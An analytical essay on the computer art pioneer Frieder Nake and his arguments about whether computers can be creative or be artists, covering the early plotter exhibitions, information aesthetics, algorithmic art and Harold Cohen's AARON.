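# Frieder Nake on whether computers can be creative or be artists

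## How did Nake come to the question, and what had he said about it by 1971?

Frieder Nake (born 1938) is a German mathematician and computer scientist who in 1965 was among the first three people to exhibit computer-generated drawings. He studied in Stuttgart, took a doctorate in probability theory there in 1967, worked in Toronto and Vancouver around the end of the decade, and later became a professor at the University of Bremen. By his own account, he stayed away from the art world from the early 1970s until about 1984, working instead on computer science and New Left politics. He has since gone back to making and showing images. People have asked him since the first exhibitions whether a computer can be creative or be an artist. His mature view is that it cannot, because the creative act belongs to the human who thinks out the program and the machine only carries out operations. But when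 he took up the question directly in a short note of October 1971, he declined to answer it.

Nake came to drawing through his job at the university's computing centre, where he was working in 1963. The centre's head, Walter Knödel, had ordered a Graphomat Z64 from the computer builder Konrad Zuse. The Z64 was a plotter, which moved a pen across paper by following coded commands on punched tape. Zuse had meant it for surveying, meteorology and road construction. Stuttgart's computer came from another manufacturer, so no software existed to connect the two, and Knödel asked Nake to write it. Nake recalled in DAM's *Think the Image, Don’t Make it!*, a conversation recorded in September 2025, that he agreed even though he had no idea how to do it. The plotter had not arrived, so he wrote his first programs without being able to test them and took the tapes to Zuse's works in Bad Hersfeld. The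 machine there kept stopping after five minutes, until he picked scraps of punched-out paper off the floor and glued them back into some of the holes.

He was writing algorithms, which are finite, exact descriptions of steps that a machine can carry out. To draw a line, for example, a plotter needs the coordinates of both ends, whereas a draughtsman can work from approximate positions. In the 1960s most people called pictures generated in this way "computer art". Nake (2012), in *Construction and Intuition*, objects that this term defines an art by its instrument, which art history had never done before. He finds "digital art" no better because, as he told Munk in *Frieder Nake Discusses Algorithmic Origins and True Computer Images with Bettina Munk*, "digital" describes only how a machine encodes and stores an image. His own term is "algorithmic art", meaning art whose maker writes the algorithm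 that generates the work.

### Three exhibitions in 1965

Three men who had computers at their workplaces showed such drawings in 1965, and each had begun without knowing of the others. Georg Nees, of Siemens in Erlangen, exhibited first, from 5 to 19 February, in gallery rooms at Stuttgart's Technische Hochschule. A. Michael Noll of Bell Telephone Laboratories showed his at the Howard Wise Gallery in New York from 6 to 24 April, alongside Bela Julesz's dot patterns for research on vision. Nake exhibited from 5 to 26 November at Galerie Wendelin Niedlich, a Stuttgart bookshop and gallery, which hung Nees's drawings again beside his. Many of the early pictures were simple figures of straight lines with their corners placed at random. Nake himself reports a later finding that Joan Shogren seems to have displayed computer-generated drawings at San Jose State in May 1963, before any of these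 shows.

Max Bense, who had invited Nees, was a philosopher whose Monday lectures drew the intellectuals of Stuttgart. Nake attended them every semester, and Smith (2019), in *An Interview with Frieder Nake*, counts him and Nees as core members of the informal "Stuttgart School" around Bense. Bense and Abraham Moles, a physicist and psychologist in Strasbourg, had founded information aesthetics. It aimed to measure aesthetic value with information theory, the mathematics of messages that Claude Shannon had developed for communication systems. In Bense's version, the measure was to depend on the object alone. Nake (2012), in *Information Aesthetics*, compares this to a thermometer that reads 21 degrees both for someone who comes in from the frost and finds the room hot and for those who have been sitting there and feel chilly. According to Nake, the Nazi regime had used aesthetics so successfully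 to display its power that many intellectuals afterwards wanted a theory with nothing emotional or irrational in it.

For Nees's exhibition, Bense wrote a brief essay, *Projekte generativer Ästhetik*, that moved this programme from analysis to production. If rules and numbers can describe what makes an object aesthetic, people can also use them to make such objects. He gave the name "generative aesthetics" to all the operations, rules and theorems that one can use to deliberately produce aesthetic states in a set of material elements. He compared it with Noam Chomsky's generative grammar, in which explicit rules produce the sentences of a language.

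The drawings puzzled critics, who asked whether they were art at all and whether the human, the computer or the drawing machine had created them. Nake reports both questions with some impatience. Newspapers made fun of the second one. In the conversation with DAM, he remembers a half-page article in the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* about a show he organised in Darmstadt in February 1966. The article portrayed him sitting in a café, flicking cream off his trousers, while the computer made his pictures next door.

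One answer from the time itself survives, and Bense wrote it. In his text for the November opening, reprinted a quarter of a century later, Bense (1990), in *Computergrafik*, calls the program the essential thing in this kind of production. He credits Zuse with a clear distinction between the mere drawing device and the program that varies the path of its pen. The program, he writes, is in general a product of consciousness and therefore human. Then comes a qualification that sits badly with Nake's later position: in certain respects machines could develop the program too, in a way analogous to consciousness. (The editor's note to the reprint has Bense delivering the speech in person and dates its first printing to 1966. Nake remembers that Bense did not come and that the text stayed unpublished.)

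Bense liked to call the new work *künstliche Kunst*, artificial art, and 24 years later Nake used the phrase as the title of an essay. The essay (Nake, 1989) reconstructs the reasoning of the early 1960s. On this reasoning, art had always been artificial because humans make it, but its means were archaic and far from modern technology. Art would become deliberately artificial once a machine produced it. Nake treats this programme with irony, and sets mathematical models beside the asphalting of the earth. Still, if "artificial" means "made by humans", as the programme assumes, a picture from a computer is as much a human product as any other artefact, and the newspaper's joke no longer works.

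### Generative Aesthetics I

The 1965 programs applied no aesthetic standard. Nake looked at what the plotter had drawn and threw much of it away. In 1968/69 a stipend at the University of Toronto left him free to work on what he liked, and he used it to take Bense's idea literally. His program Generative Aesthetics I was meant to take aesthetic criteria as input and produce a picture that met them.

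The program works on a repertoire of signs, in practice colours, each with a relative frequency. Suppose that red covers half of a picture, blue a quarter, and yellow and green an eighth each. Shannon's measure of information is

H = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is the frequency of a colour and the sum runs over all the colours. Here H = ½·1 + ¼·2 + ⅛·3 + ⅛·3 = 1.75 bits. A bit corresponds to one yes-or-no question: somebody who must find out the colour of a spot picked at random, and who asks first about red, then blue, then yellow, needs 1.75 questions on average. With four colours in equal parts the figure is 2, the highest that four colours allow. The lower H is, the more predictable the picture.

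Bense's followers had built further measures on this one. Helmar Frank defined the surprise of a sign as −log₂ p divided by H, so rare colours score high. In the example, yellow scores 1.71 and red 0.57. A companion measure, which Nake translates as "conspicuity" in one text and "penetration" in the other, multiplies surprise by frequency, so it is higher for colours that appear often without becoming too familiar. It is 0.29 for red and blue, and 0.21 for yellow and green. The person running the program set an interval for each measure and each colour, such as a surprise between 1.5 and 2 for yellow. Four colours allow up to eight such constraints, and Nake could also restrict H and the frequencies.

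Within the limits, the program searched for the set of frequencies that scored best on a formula for aesthetic measure. The American mathematician George David Birkhoff had proposed around 1930 that aesthetic measure is order divided by complexity. Gunzenhäuser, another of the Stuttgart theorists, used H for complexity and redundancy, the fraction by which H falls short of its maximum, for order. The four colours in the example have a redundancy of (2 − 1.75)/2 = 0.125, which divided by 1.75 gives an aesthetic measure of about 0.07, while four equally frequent colours would score zero.

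The score rises as a picture approaches a single colour. A picture that is 97 per cent red, with one per cent of each other colour, scores about 3.6, about fifty times as much as the example. Only the constraints prevented the optimum from being a blank red panel. Nake included an option to request the lowest score instead of the highest. He remarks that requesting a maximum meant trusting the formula to produce a good or even beautiful picture, while requesting a minimum meant not really trusting it.

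Mathematicians call this a non-linear optimisation problem. The program had to determine whether any solution existed and then approximate the best one with heuristics, search rules that usually help but guarantee nothing. And the solution, when it came, was still no picture. It was a probability distribution, a statement of the kind "half red, a quarter blue", which stripes, a fine mosaic and a few large blocks can all satisfy. According to Nake, people had not really been aware until then that the measures of information aesthetics lump all such pictures together. (The infinite class of images behind a single description later became the centre of his own theory.)

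So a second part of the program had to put the colours in their places, using a structure that computer scientists later called a quadtree. The program cuts the square into four equal quadrants and divides the colours among them, keeping the total amount of each colour the same. In the example there is enough red to fill two quadrants, enough blue for one, and enough yellow and green for half a quadrant each. One possible division makes the first quadrant all red, the second half red and half blue, the third half red and half yellow, and the fourth half blue and half green. The first quadrant is then finished. The program divides each of the others in the same way, and continues until every square holds a single colour or has reached the minimum size.

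Toronto had no colour plotter, so Nake sent the results to a line printer, which produced a list of the measures and a pattern of symbols, one for each colour. This was fast, and he printed many dozens of patterns, but he turned only two into pictures. He and a group of young artists glued small pieces of coloured cardboard onto panels 128 centimetres square. One panel is now in the Museum Abteiberg in Mönchengladbach, and his mother threw the other away.

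Nake concluded that formally defined aesthetics of this kind did not work, and recalls that he stopped believing in it. He has good theoretical grounds. Shannon's H describes a source that keeps sending messages, but the theorists applied it to a single finished picture, treating the frequencies they had counted as the probabilities of a source. H also depends only on proportions, not on shape, symmetry or neighbourhood. The experiment is weaker evidence. Nake had meant the program as a base for empirical research, which he never carried out. In 2012, he was "not so sure any more" that he had been right to stop. He had made too few experiments, without a systematic design, had not analysed the results carefully enough, and had invited nobody else to try the program. He thought that someone might take the project up again. One family of formulas failed in Toronto, and a program with better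 criteria might have done better.

### "There Should Be No Computer Art"

In April 1970 Nake presented a paper on two picture-generating programs at a computer graphics symposium at Brunel University, near London. Benthall (1970), in *Technology and Art 15*, a column in the magazine *Studio International*, called the paper's intellectual rigour "tragic in its misdirectedness". Nake had assumed that every object has aesthetic aspects, which one can investigate even if the object has no aesthetic merit. Benthall answered that one might as well say that every object has divine aspects. He doubted that aesthetic properties exist outside a particular society and culture, and he thought that computer graphics as an art had come near a dead end.

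Nake later told Munk that his doubts had begun in Toronto. In Vancouver he expressed them in three short texts for *PAGE*, the bulletin of the London-based Computer Arts Society. The first, a statement in the eighth issue, announced that he would no longer take part in exhibitions. The society's *PAGE Magazine Archives* date that issue to May 1970. The second, a note published in October 1971, made his break notorious.

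Nake (1971), in *There should be no Computer Art*, begins by conceding much to critics such as Benthall. He agrees that computers had brought interesting new methods, and with them a new relationship between creator and creation, but had not expanded what art can produce or advanced its results.

Nake is angry at the art market. He writes that the most powerful person in the art world is the dealer, who decides what sells and in effect creates the styles. Each autumn New York presents a new fashion in pictures, as Paris does in clothes and Detroit in cars, and computer art is one of the latest. Artists had begun to see that their work gave bourgeois society an aesthetic justification, and some were rejecting prizes, disrupting big exhibitions and forming cooperatives to get free of the galleries. Nake found it especially strange that outsiders from technology, dazzled by their own methods,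 entered the art world just then and submitted to the laws of the market. He had been one of those outsiders. If his memory in the conversation with DAM is right, he mocked the market a little even then by pricing the drawings in his 1965 show according to how many minutes the plotter took to draw them.

Midway through this argument, Nake writes that whether a computer is creative or is an artist, and similar questions, "should not be considered serious questions, period". He dismisses them on political grounds, as irrelevant in light of the problems people face at the end of the twentieth century. In the 1971 note he does not discuss what machines can and cannot do, or claim that creation needs a human being, so a reader who firmly believed in creative computers could accept the whole argument. He made his case against the machine as creator in later texts.

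He wanted computers to be used instead for, say, a film on the distribution of wealth. The film would matter for its content, and a satisfying presentation would make people more interested in that content. He explains this in the terms of information aesthetics, which separates semantic information (what a message conveys) from aesthetic information (how it appears). Aesthetic information by itself, he writes, interests only the rich and the ruling; for everyone else it comes along with other information. He concludes that people should use computers to help investigate aesthetic phenomena as part of daily life and stop using them to supply galleries with pictures.

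He closes by proposing four research projects. One would study the artist's alienation from the product, including the good and bad effects of the division of labour that technology brings into art. The others would rigorously describe the repertoires of signs that individual artists and styles have used, test the aesthetic measures defined so far by experiment, and examine the importance of aesthetic information in education, propaganda and the places where people live and work. These proposals do not fit well with his later account of losing faith in numerical aesthetics in Toronto. Three of the four depend on numerical aesthetics, and in the last he explicitly calls for a rigorous numerical definition of aesthetic information. His 1971 publications suggest that he had given up exhibiting but still wanted somebody to carry out the tests he had left undone in Toronto.

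## Where does Nake locate the creative act?

Since his return to art, Nake has given the answer he withheld in 1971. The artist thinks out a whole class of images and writes an algorithm that describes it, and the machine makes the individual pictures. In *Algorithmic Art*, a 2014 editorial for the journal *Leonardo*, Nake calls the machine's contribution marginal.

Nake's slogan for this division of labour is "Think the image, don't make it". He explains in his workshop slides, *think the image* (Nake, 2020), that a machine that does the making needs a description of what to do, so thinking an image means describing how to make it. A painter who pictures the finished canvas beforehand is thinking *of* an image, whereas Nake's artist has to work out a procedure.

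### The random polygon

One of the drawings he showed in 1965 is a polygon, a sequence of points joined by straight lines. The algorithm is short:

1. Choose a first point.
2. Choose the x-coordinate of the next point from a probability distribution Fx, and its y-coordinate from a distribution Fy.
3. Draw a straight line from the previous point to the new one.
4. Treat the new point as the previous one and return to step 2, until the polygon has enough points.

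Suppose the sheet measures 100 units each way and both distributions are uniform, so all positions are equally likely. The first three points might be (12, 80), (67, 31) and (45, 90), and the pen joins them in that order. After many steps, corners are spread all over the sheet. If the artist replaces Fx, the horizontal distribution, with a bell curve centred on 50, most corners fall near the vertical middle line, and the drawing becomes a tall, dense tangle with a few spikes at the sides. Noll's *Gaussian-Quadratic* takes its horizontal positions from a bell curve and its vertical ones from a fixed quadratic formula. Nake points out that the principle behind Noll's drawing and his own is exactly the same.

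The artist decides what all the drawings have in common by choosing the distributions Fx and Fy, the number of points, the size of the sheet, and the colour and width that make the line visible. The machine calculates the coordinates, which differ from drawing to drawing. Nake writes that "experience, intuition, or creativity", whichever word one prefers, goes into the choice of the distributions. The workshop slides contain a complete program that shows all these decisions: a canvas of 800 by 800 pixels, a margin of 20, a black line one pixel wide, and a lower and an upper limit for the number of corners. Both limits are 4, so the program always draws a closed figure with four corners. Changing both to 50 produces a dense tangle of lines and alters every drawing the program can generate.

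Nees made different decisions for his *23-Ecke* of 1965. He divided the sheet into an invisible grid of 19 by 14 cells and filled each cell with a figure of 23 corners. The pen starts anywhere in the cell and draws horizontal and vertical lines in turn. The length of each line is random, and so is whether it goes left or right, or up or down. A slanting line then joins the last point to the first. Nees wrote this line into the rule, so every figure has it. Nake thinks it adds a great deal, because it breaks the right-angled order and surprises the viewer. The sheet is one instance of a class of sheets, but it also shows 266 instances of a class of figures, so a viewer gets some idea of that class from a single picture. The choices of direction alone combine in several million ways, and according to Nake it would in all likelihood take thousands of years for a figure to come up again.

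### Is the class infinite?

Nake usually calls the class infinite, reasoning that nobody would go through the drudgery of writing a program for just one drawing. But he writes "infinite (or very large)" when he makes this argument in *Behind the Canvas* (Nake, 2008), and elsewhere he has preferred "potentially infinite".

The hedges are necessary because the size of the class depends on which coordinates are allowed. If they may be any real numbers, the class is infinite, since even a single line can lie in infinitely many positions. But plotters and screens have a limited number of positions. On a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 points, each corner can be in a million places, so a polygon with 20 corners can take (10⁶)²⁰ = 10¹²⁰ forms. Only about half as many drawings are different, because running through the corners in reverse order gives the same drawing. The total is finite but far exceeds the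 roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

The way computers produce chance lowers the figure much further. As Nake told DAM, real randomness is impossible for a computer, which calculates its "random" numbers from a formula. Many programs start the calculation from a single number, the seed, and the same seed always leads to the same drawing. A 32-bit seed has 2³² possible values, so a program that gets all its random numbers from one can produce at most about 4.3 billion of the 10¹²⁰ polygons. Nake describes a similar limit in Le Random's interview *Frieder Nake on “Machinic” Miracles* (2024), where he says that a good random number generator would run for perhaps a month before repeating itself.

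His argument still holds with the smaller number. The plotter needed three hours for his best-known drawing, and at that speed 4.3 billion drawings would take about 1.5 million years. Just looking at each one for a second would take 136 years. The artist cannot have imagined these pictures one by one and cannot check them all afterwards, so he controls them only through the description.

Some classes are much smaller, however. In *Someone Is Always Already There In Front Of You*, Nake (2018) sketches a program that would imitate the nested squares Josef Albers painted for 26 years. It would choose the colours at random and sometimes leave out a square, and Nake is "pretty sure" that years would pass before the results began to repeat. He does not say how many colours the program would use. With 100 colours, four squares allow 100 million combinations. At one picture a second, the first repeat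 would come on average after about three and a half hours, because each new picture can match any of the earlier ones. Looking through the whole class at that rate would take a little over three years.

### Surface and subface

Nake holds that a digital image always exists twice, as a surface that people see and a subface that the computer processes. The surface of his random polygon is a tangle that the eye soon can't follow. Its subface consists of coordinates and instructions, and anyone who reads them can tell at once that the whole drawing is a single line. In his series *Bundles of straight lines*, also from 1965, the program divides the sheet into fields that govern the composition but exist only in the subface. Within each field, it moves along a carrier line at random intervals and draws strokes up or down at changing angles.

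It can be very hard to work out the algorithm from the surface of a picture. Nake and Susan Grabowski (2017), in *Think the Image, Don't Make It!*, discuss "re-coding", the attempt to write a new program for an old computer drawing whose code is unavailable. They easily re-code a simple drawing by Nees. Nake's 1966 program *Walk-through-Raster*, by contrast, produces a chain of signs in which each sign depends, with a certain probability, on the one before. The probabilities change along the way, and the program then lays the chain out over the plane. Nake and Grabowski think it extremely unlikely that anyone would guess this process from a picture.

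They also reject scanning a drawing, storing it and printing it on request. This would reproduce any drawing perfectly, but it evades the task because the program does not construct anything. A proper re-coding must be able to generate further pictures that a viewer would assign to the same class, and need not match the original in every detail. This requirement shows how seriously they take the class, but it also exposes an ambiguity in Nake's view. He places the art sometimes in the infinite class and sometimes in the algorithm, which are not quite the same, since two different programs can describe the same class.

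Nake has another reason for locating the creative act in the algorithm. He holds that an artist gives shape to an idea by overcoming the resistance of a material, and that in algorithmic art the algorithm is that material. The artist has to build it up, whereas a sculptor can cut stone away. The operating system corresponds to the canvas, and libraries of ready-made routines correspond to the paints.

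His memories partly support the comparison. The Stuttgart computer of 1963 had no operating system, so he planned on paper which command would go into which storage cell. He worked from eight in the evening until eight in the morning, and whenever something failed he had to find the detail he had forgotten. The material could also change the idea. In 1965, as he recalls in *An Interview with Frieder Nake*, he was studying a booklet of drawings by Paul Klee. They looked so simple that he felt he must be able to program them, but he was sure he would fail if he tried to simulate the stroke of Klee's hand. He gave up the stroke and adopted Klee's way of massing small elements into scenes. The result was the drawing he later named *Homage to Paul Klee*.

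The comparison is not exact, because stone is already hard when the sculptor starts work, but an algorithm does not exist until somebody writes it. The algorithm's resistance seems to come from the requirement that a machine be able to carry out every step. Nake and Grabowski divide the work of meeting this requirement into three reductions: from a process in the world to signs, from signs to their form without meaning, and from form to what is computable.

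### A concept that a machine can execute

In a founding text of conceptual art, Sol LeWitt wrote in 1967, "The idea becomes a machine that makes the art." Nake (2011) replies in *Paragraphs on Computer Art, Past and Present* that exactly this had happened some years earlier. Both men rank the concept above the physical work and leave the execution to others.

They differ in how much the concept specifies. In 1976, the Whitney Museum in New York acquired LeWitt's *Wall Drawing #289* as a typed set of instructions, which Nake reproduces in *Machines, Programs, and Aesthetics* (2018). The instructions call for white lines on four black walls, running to points on a six-inch grid. On the first wall, 24 lines start from the centre. The instructions do not specify which grid points the lines should reach, so the people who execute the drawing must choose them, along with the paint and the brush.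 Another of LeWitt's instructions calls for vertical lines that are "not straight" and have "maximum density", and everyone who follows it will draw them differently.

Nake says that people interpret an instruction, while a computer "determines" it, meaning that it arrives at the single operation the code prescribes. An artist who wants variation must therefore specify a calculation that produces it. Because a computer can execute the concept immediately and keep doing so for as long as anybody likes, Nake calls algorithmic art "computable conceptual art". One could argue that LeWitt's assistants deserve some credit for creating the drawing, because they use their judgement. That argument doesn't apply to the computer, which on Nake's account uses none.

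Nake is less careful when he claims to have been first. In the 2011 text he calls algorithmic art the elder or younger brother of conceptual art and, two paragraphs later, its mother. The dates are consistent with the two having developed in parallel. Nake and Grabowski do not know whether LeWitt had heard of the 1965 exhibitions.

### Masterpieces and discarded drawings

Because Nake regards the work as a class of pictures, he concludes that algorithmic art has no masterpieces in the traditional sense. Each drawing is only one instance, "a consolation for those who need to see rather than think". People who want to find a masterpiece would have to compare algorithms, and he admits that nobody is prepared to do so. Nake and Grabowski suggest questions for such a comparison, such as whether most instances give pleasure and which parameter settings lead to good ones. They expect that only experiments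 could answer these questions.

The history of *Homage to Paul Klee* does not fit this doctrine well. Nake could have sold each buyer a different instance, but people wanted that particular drawing. He told Munk that he had the plotter redraw it from the same punched tape perhaps twenty or thirty times, and then issued a silkscreen edition of 40.

Nake also chooses among the instances himself, as he did in 1965 when he discarded many of the plotter's drawings. Asked in 2025 whether he made aesthetic decisions about the results, he answered, "Yes, always." When he wants a series of 40 prints, he quickly generates 100 or 200 images, then spends a long time choosing by taste alone, rejecting between 60 and 80 per cent. The algorithm describes a class that includes the rejects, and it doesn't determine which pictures visitors finally see. Nake and Grabowski grant that everyone has favourites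 but say that judgements of single images are no longer at the centre of this art. Yet these judgements matter a good deal in Nake's own practice, and he seems to recognise this. When Munk asked whether he had left the selection to chance, he protested that talk of the computer as an artist "would suddenly make sense" if he had, then called such talk nonsense.

One drawing from 1965 shows why selection matters. The program dissolves a white circle inwards and outwards in growing swerves. At one place it could not calculate the path from one point to the next in the normal way, and the detour left a sudden spike. Nake says this spike defines the whole picture, and counts it as a case of the algorithm forcing the machine to do something aesthetically remarkable. He holds that whatever the machine does, however unexpected, was implicit in the description. He told Smith that one could in principle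 list everything an algorithm can do, but that in practice people "rather wait and see". If the results amaze them, he said, the credit belongs to the humans who built the system.

The principle may well be true, but it does not show that Nake thought of the spike, because a description can have consequences its author never thought of. He certainly saw the value of the spike once it was there, and kept the sheet. His creative work therefore has at least two parts, writing the algorithm and judging what comes out. "Think the image, don't make it" describes only the first. Both parts are human, so including the second gives no reason to credit the machine with creativity.

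### Programs that run live

Nake began making moving images in 2004, for a solo exhibition at the Kunsthalle Bremen, and has since become stricter about what counts as algorithmic art. In the 2024 interview he says that a work must keep changing and that the computer must be present and running while people watch. He does not accept a video recording, even if an algorithm generated it. He assigns still images on walls, including those that made him known, to the "pre-history" of algorithmic art.

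*Colour Grid* (2025), a software work for the exhibition at DAM in Berlin, meets the demand. The program calculates its image on the spot and keeps changing it. If the gallery switches it off at night and on again in the morning, a different image of the same kind appears. When a visitor asked whether the grid might turn a single colour in 50 billion years, Nake replied that it might happen in 1,000. He told Munk that he prefers such works because computers are good at repeating simple calculations reliably and in huge numbers, and a stream of new images uses this ability, whereas a film repeats a fixed sequence. He added that the dynamically calculated image never recurs. This is not strictly true, since a computer with limited memory and no outside input must eventually return to an earlier state, but that would take too long for any visitor to see.

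A live program also brings his practice closer to his theory. The audience sees whatever images *Colour Grid* generates, because he cannot discard the weak ones first. He can still test and adjust the program, but then he is judging the class of images by samples and changing its description.

### Who decides that it is art?

Nake separates producing a work from turning it into art. He takes the distinction from Marcel Duchamp, the French artist who signed a shop-bought urinal in 1917 and titled it *Fountain*. Duchamp argued in a 1957 lecture that the artist does not perform the creative act alone, because the spectator adds to the work by interpreting it, and later generations sometimes reverse the verdict. Nake concludes that people make works, but only society can accept them as art. He uses this against critics who dismissed the early drawings because they came from "only mathematicians".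 He asks how anyone who was not born an artist could become one if art is whatever artists make.

Nake does not always keep to this view. In the *Leonardo* editorial he says that someone who uses only packaged software remains a "digital Sunday painter". He says their work will not become acknowledged art, even if a gallery sells it and critics are enthusiastic. But if society decides what counts as art, Nake cannot know this in advance. Perhaps he means only that the work is not *algorithmic* art, which for him begins when somebody develops an algorithm. That would be a reasonable point about genre, but it would not settle the work's status as art.

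Duchamp's lecture also complicates the idea that the creative act belongs to the programmer. If spectators contribute to it, the programmer is not its only source. Nake partly accepts this, but he still counts only people as contributors. In 2012 he wrote that creativity seems to emerge when several people interact in different roles.

Nake said in 2018 that an algorithm can generate aesthetically interesting results, but that whether this actually happens "is not an issue of the algorithm". It follows that society could accept a machine's product as art without the machine being an artist. Duchamp's *Fountain* is a precedent, since the art world eventually accepted it and nobody regards the urinal's manufacturer as the artist. But Duchamp's view does not rule out a machine artist. Nake describes how some people establish themselves so firmly "in the hall of art" that the public accepts whatever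 they do. If being an artist is partly a standing of this kind, a society could one day grant it to a machine. To show that this would be a mistake, Nake needs an argument about what machines can do.

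## Why does Nake say that the machine does not create?

Nake worked out his reasons in two texts that grew out of a 2009 seminar on computational creativity at Schloss Dagstuhl, a conference centre for computer scientists in Germany. He wrote the essay *Humans Create, Occasionally. Computers Operate, Always* for the seminar. In it, he calls the essay "a bit of a grumble" and recalls that his first reaction to the invitation was "oh no, not again!" The 2012 chapter *Construction and Intuition* is more careful. Neither text offers a proof, and their arguments vary a good deal in strength.

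### Elementary operations

Near the end of the 2009 essay, Nake explains that engineers give a computer a finite set of exactly defined elementary operations, such as adding two numbers. The machine performs these one after another and never does anything else. When the sequences are long, people cannot help interpreting them as something higher, such as drawing or composing. Nake finds this human feat of interpretation remarkable and the machine's effectiveness entirely unremarkable.

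The same reduction would seem to rule out creativity in brains. A neuron receives signals from other cells and either fires or does not, and an observer who followed neurons one at a time would find no creation. Since Nake believes that people do create, listing a computer's elementary operations cannot show that it doesn't. In *An Interview with Frieder Nake* (2022), the artist Mark Amerika reminded him how vigorously he had once responded when somebody called the brain a computer. Nake said that such talk makes him feel insulted, because the machine has no life and the brain is "only life". This answer adds a premise about life, so the argument no longer rests on elementary operations alone.

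In the same interview, Nake says that computers can carry out only computable functions, those for which an algorithm exists, and that humans can also carry out functions that computers cannot. He gives no example of such a function. Nobody has shown that a brain does anything a computer could not in principle calculate.

Nake could make a better argument based on meaning, rather than on the number and simplicity of the steps. The same addition inside a computer may move the corner of a polygon or raise somebody's salary, and it counts as a step in a drawing only because people use it that way. A neuron, by contrast, seems to need no outside interpreter to take part in somebody's thinking.

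### Trivial and historic creativity

Nake says that all people are creative all the time, because anyone who does anything leaves behind something that was not there before. He calls this "trivial creativity" and places it at one end of a scale with many shades. At the other end is "historic creativity", which leads to results that nobody else has achieved or seen, though he admits that this description is a little idealised. People can use the scale to pick out areas where they could build machines that do "the same" as humans, and he expects computational creativity to lose its myth as a result.

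Nake puts "the same" in quotation marks because he thinks a machine can match the function of a human activity but never the process. His example is calculation. In the 1930s Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape, one at a time, following a fixed table of rules. A person adding 27 and 35 might count on from 27, carry a one or remember the answer, while Turing's machine would follow its table. Both arrive at 62, but no human has ever calculated the way the machine does. Nake complains that people then reverse the relation and see their own thinking as a reflection of what the machine does.

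Nake's scale of creativity causes a problem for his argument because he defines both ends by results. A plotter also produces a drawing that did not exist before. Almost every one of Nees's random 23-cornered figures is new to the world, though nobody considers each one historic. If only results counted, a machine that produced the same results as a person would have the same place on the scale. Nake avoids this conclusion by treating creativity from the start as a human activity, and activity as something people do for a purpose. To be active for a purpose, he writes, "is almost the same as being creative".

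### Purpose and interpretation

In the 2012 chapter, Nake explains purpose through semiotics, the study of signs, which distinguishes the form and arrangement of signs (syntactics), what they stand for (semantics) and what somebody uses them for (pragmatics). He holds that a machine's processes cannot really reach pragmatics. In his view, purpose depends on interest, and human interest is connected with the instinct to survive, which has nothing in common with a machine's endless repetition of operations. He writes that nothing in the world shows the slightest trace of an interest on the machine's part. But he doesn't think anyone could prove, in the mathematical sense, that machines have no interests and never will.

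After this concession, Nake can argue only from experience that no machine has shown an interest so far. This argument is weak because he never says what would count as showing one. He cannot think of a situation in which a machine would develop anything he "would be prepared to accept as 'interest'". In *Do calculating machines like drawing?*, Nake (2018) goes further and says that any statement about a machine showing judgement, motivation or intention can only be metaphorical. If so, no future observation could count against him, because his claim is now about how words may be used rather than what machines do.

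Nake's argument about interpretation uses the same three levels. Both people and computers read programs. A mathematician might call the line "x = x + 1" false, while a programmer might understand it as "count one more corner" and wonder whether it belongs elsewhere in the program. The computer adds one to the number in a storage cell. Nake says that reading, interpreting and executing are the same thing for the computer, and that it has no choice about any of them. He therefore says that the computer determines an instruction where a person would interpret it. In 2022 he put the computer's capability of interpreting at "just zero".

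But a fixed procedure can still take context into account. A translation program can use the neighbouring words to determine whether "bank" refers to a river or to money. Human interpretation may also rest on brain processes that leave no more choice than a compiler has. Nake could answer that the sentence matters to the person and not to the program. That may be right, but it repeats the claim about interest, which he says nobody can prove.

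### What Nees told the painter

Nake thinks that one exchange from 1965 contains the entire relation between computers, humans and creativity. At the opening of Nees's exhibition on 5 February, after Bense had read his text and Nees had explained his programs, an artist from the Stuttgart academy asked whether Nees would ever get the computer to simulate the artist's personal way of painting. Nees said that he would, if the artist first told him explicitly how he painted. The artists left in noisy protest. Nake's 2018 version is worded slightly differently and adds that doors slammed and that Bense ran after the artists to assure them that the pictures were "only artificial art". Nake published both versions about half a century after the event, and both include Nees's condition.

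Nake concludes that only what people make explicit, in computable form, can become a program. He then supposes that a painter agrees to describe how he paints, and does so better than any artist before him. The description exists apart from the painter, without his body and his life, and a program based on it can only approximate what he does. Meanwhile he goes on living, and his painting changes. Nake writes that even if the programmers hired him as a permanent consultant on his own mechanisation, the gap between the program and his painting would remain.

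This is a good argument against confusing a program with the painter it imitates, but it doesn't rule out machine creativity, because an imperfect copy of a creative person could still create something. A pupil also gets only an approximation of how a teacher paints from the teacher's explanations, and may go on to paint well in a different way. Nees's condition is also open to doubt, because systems that learn from example pictures don't need the painter to explain anything, and even a programmer who writes every rule himself need not describe how a person paints.

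### Harold Cohen and AARON

Harold Cohen wrote such rules for four decades. An established British painter, he had shown rule-based pictures at the Venice Biennale in 1966, and he first encountered a computer after moving to the University of California, San Diego, in 1968. His program AARON dates from 1973. By the late 1980s it could draw people in garden-like settings without help. Cohen (1988) explains in *How to Draw Three People in a Botanical Garden* that this took knowledge of how people are built and move, how plants grow, and how to represent such things in a drawing.

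For much of its history AARON consisted of condition–action rules. The computer tests a rule's condition and, if it is true, performs the action. Nake's example is "if there is a figure ahead, turn left or right". The programmer must define every term in the rule. For instance, "figure ahead" might mean that a line already drawn lies within ten units of the pen in its direction of travel. Suppose another rule turns the pen towards the centre when it is within five units of the sheet's edge. When the pen approaches a figure close to the edge, both conditions hold. The system can then use the first applicable rule on its list, or collect all the applicable rules and select one. The rules also affect one another, since each action changes the conditions for the next. According to Nake, AARON grew so large that Cohen was no longer sure he understood how its rules depended on each other.

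In the late 1970s Cohen joked that he would be the first artist to have a posthumous exhibition of new work. Nake asks whether this would prove that the program, AARON, was creative in its own right. He answers that it has only a "pseudo-creativity", confined to its rules and the admittedly wide range of possibilities they allow. He doesn't think that rules for changing rules would remove this limit. For example, a meta-rule might replace "turn left or right" with "turn left" after ten crowded drawings in a row. AARON would then draw differently, but only when and how the meta-rule prescribes. A programmer could add meta-meta-rules to change the meta-rules, and so on, but nothing in the program could change the top level, so the result would be a larger program with fixed rules. Nake says that humans, by contrast, "can always cross borders", as the mathematicians of the 1960s did when they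 shifted the interest of art from the single work to the infinite class.

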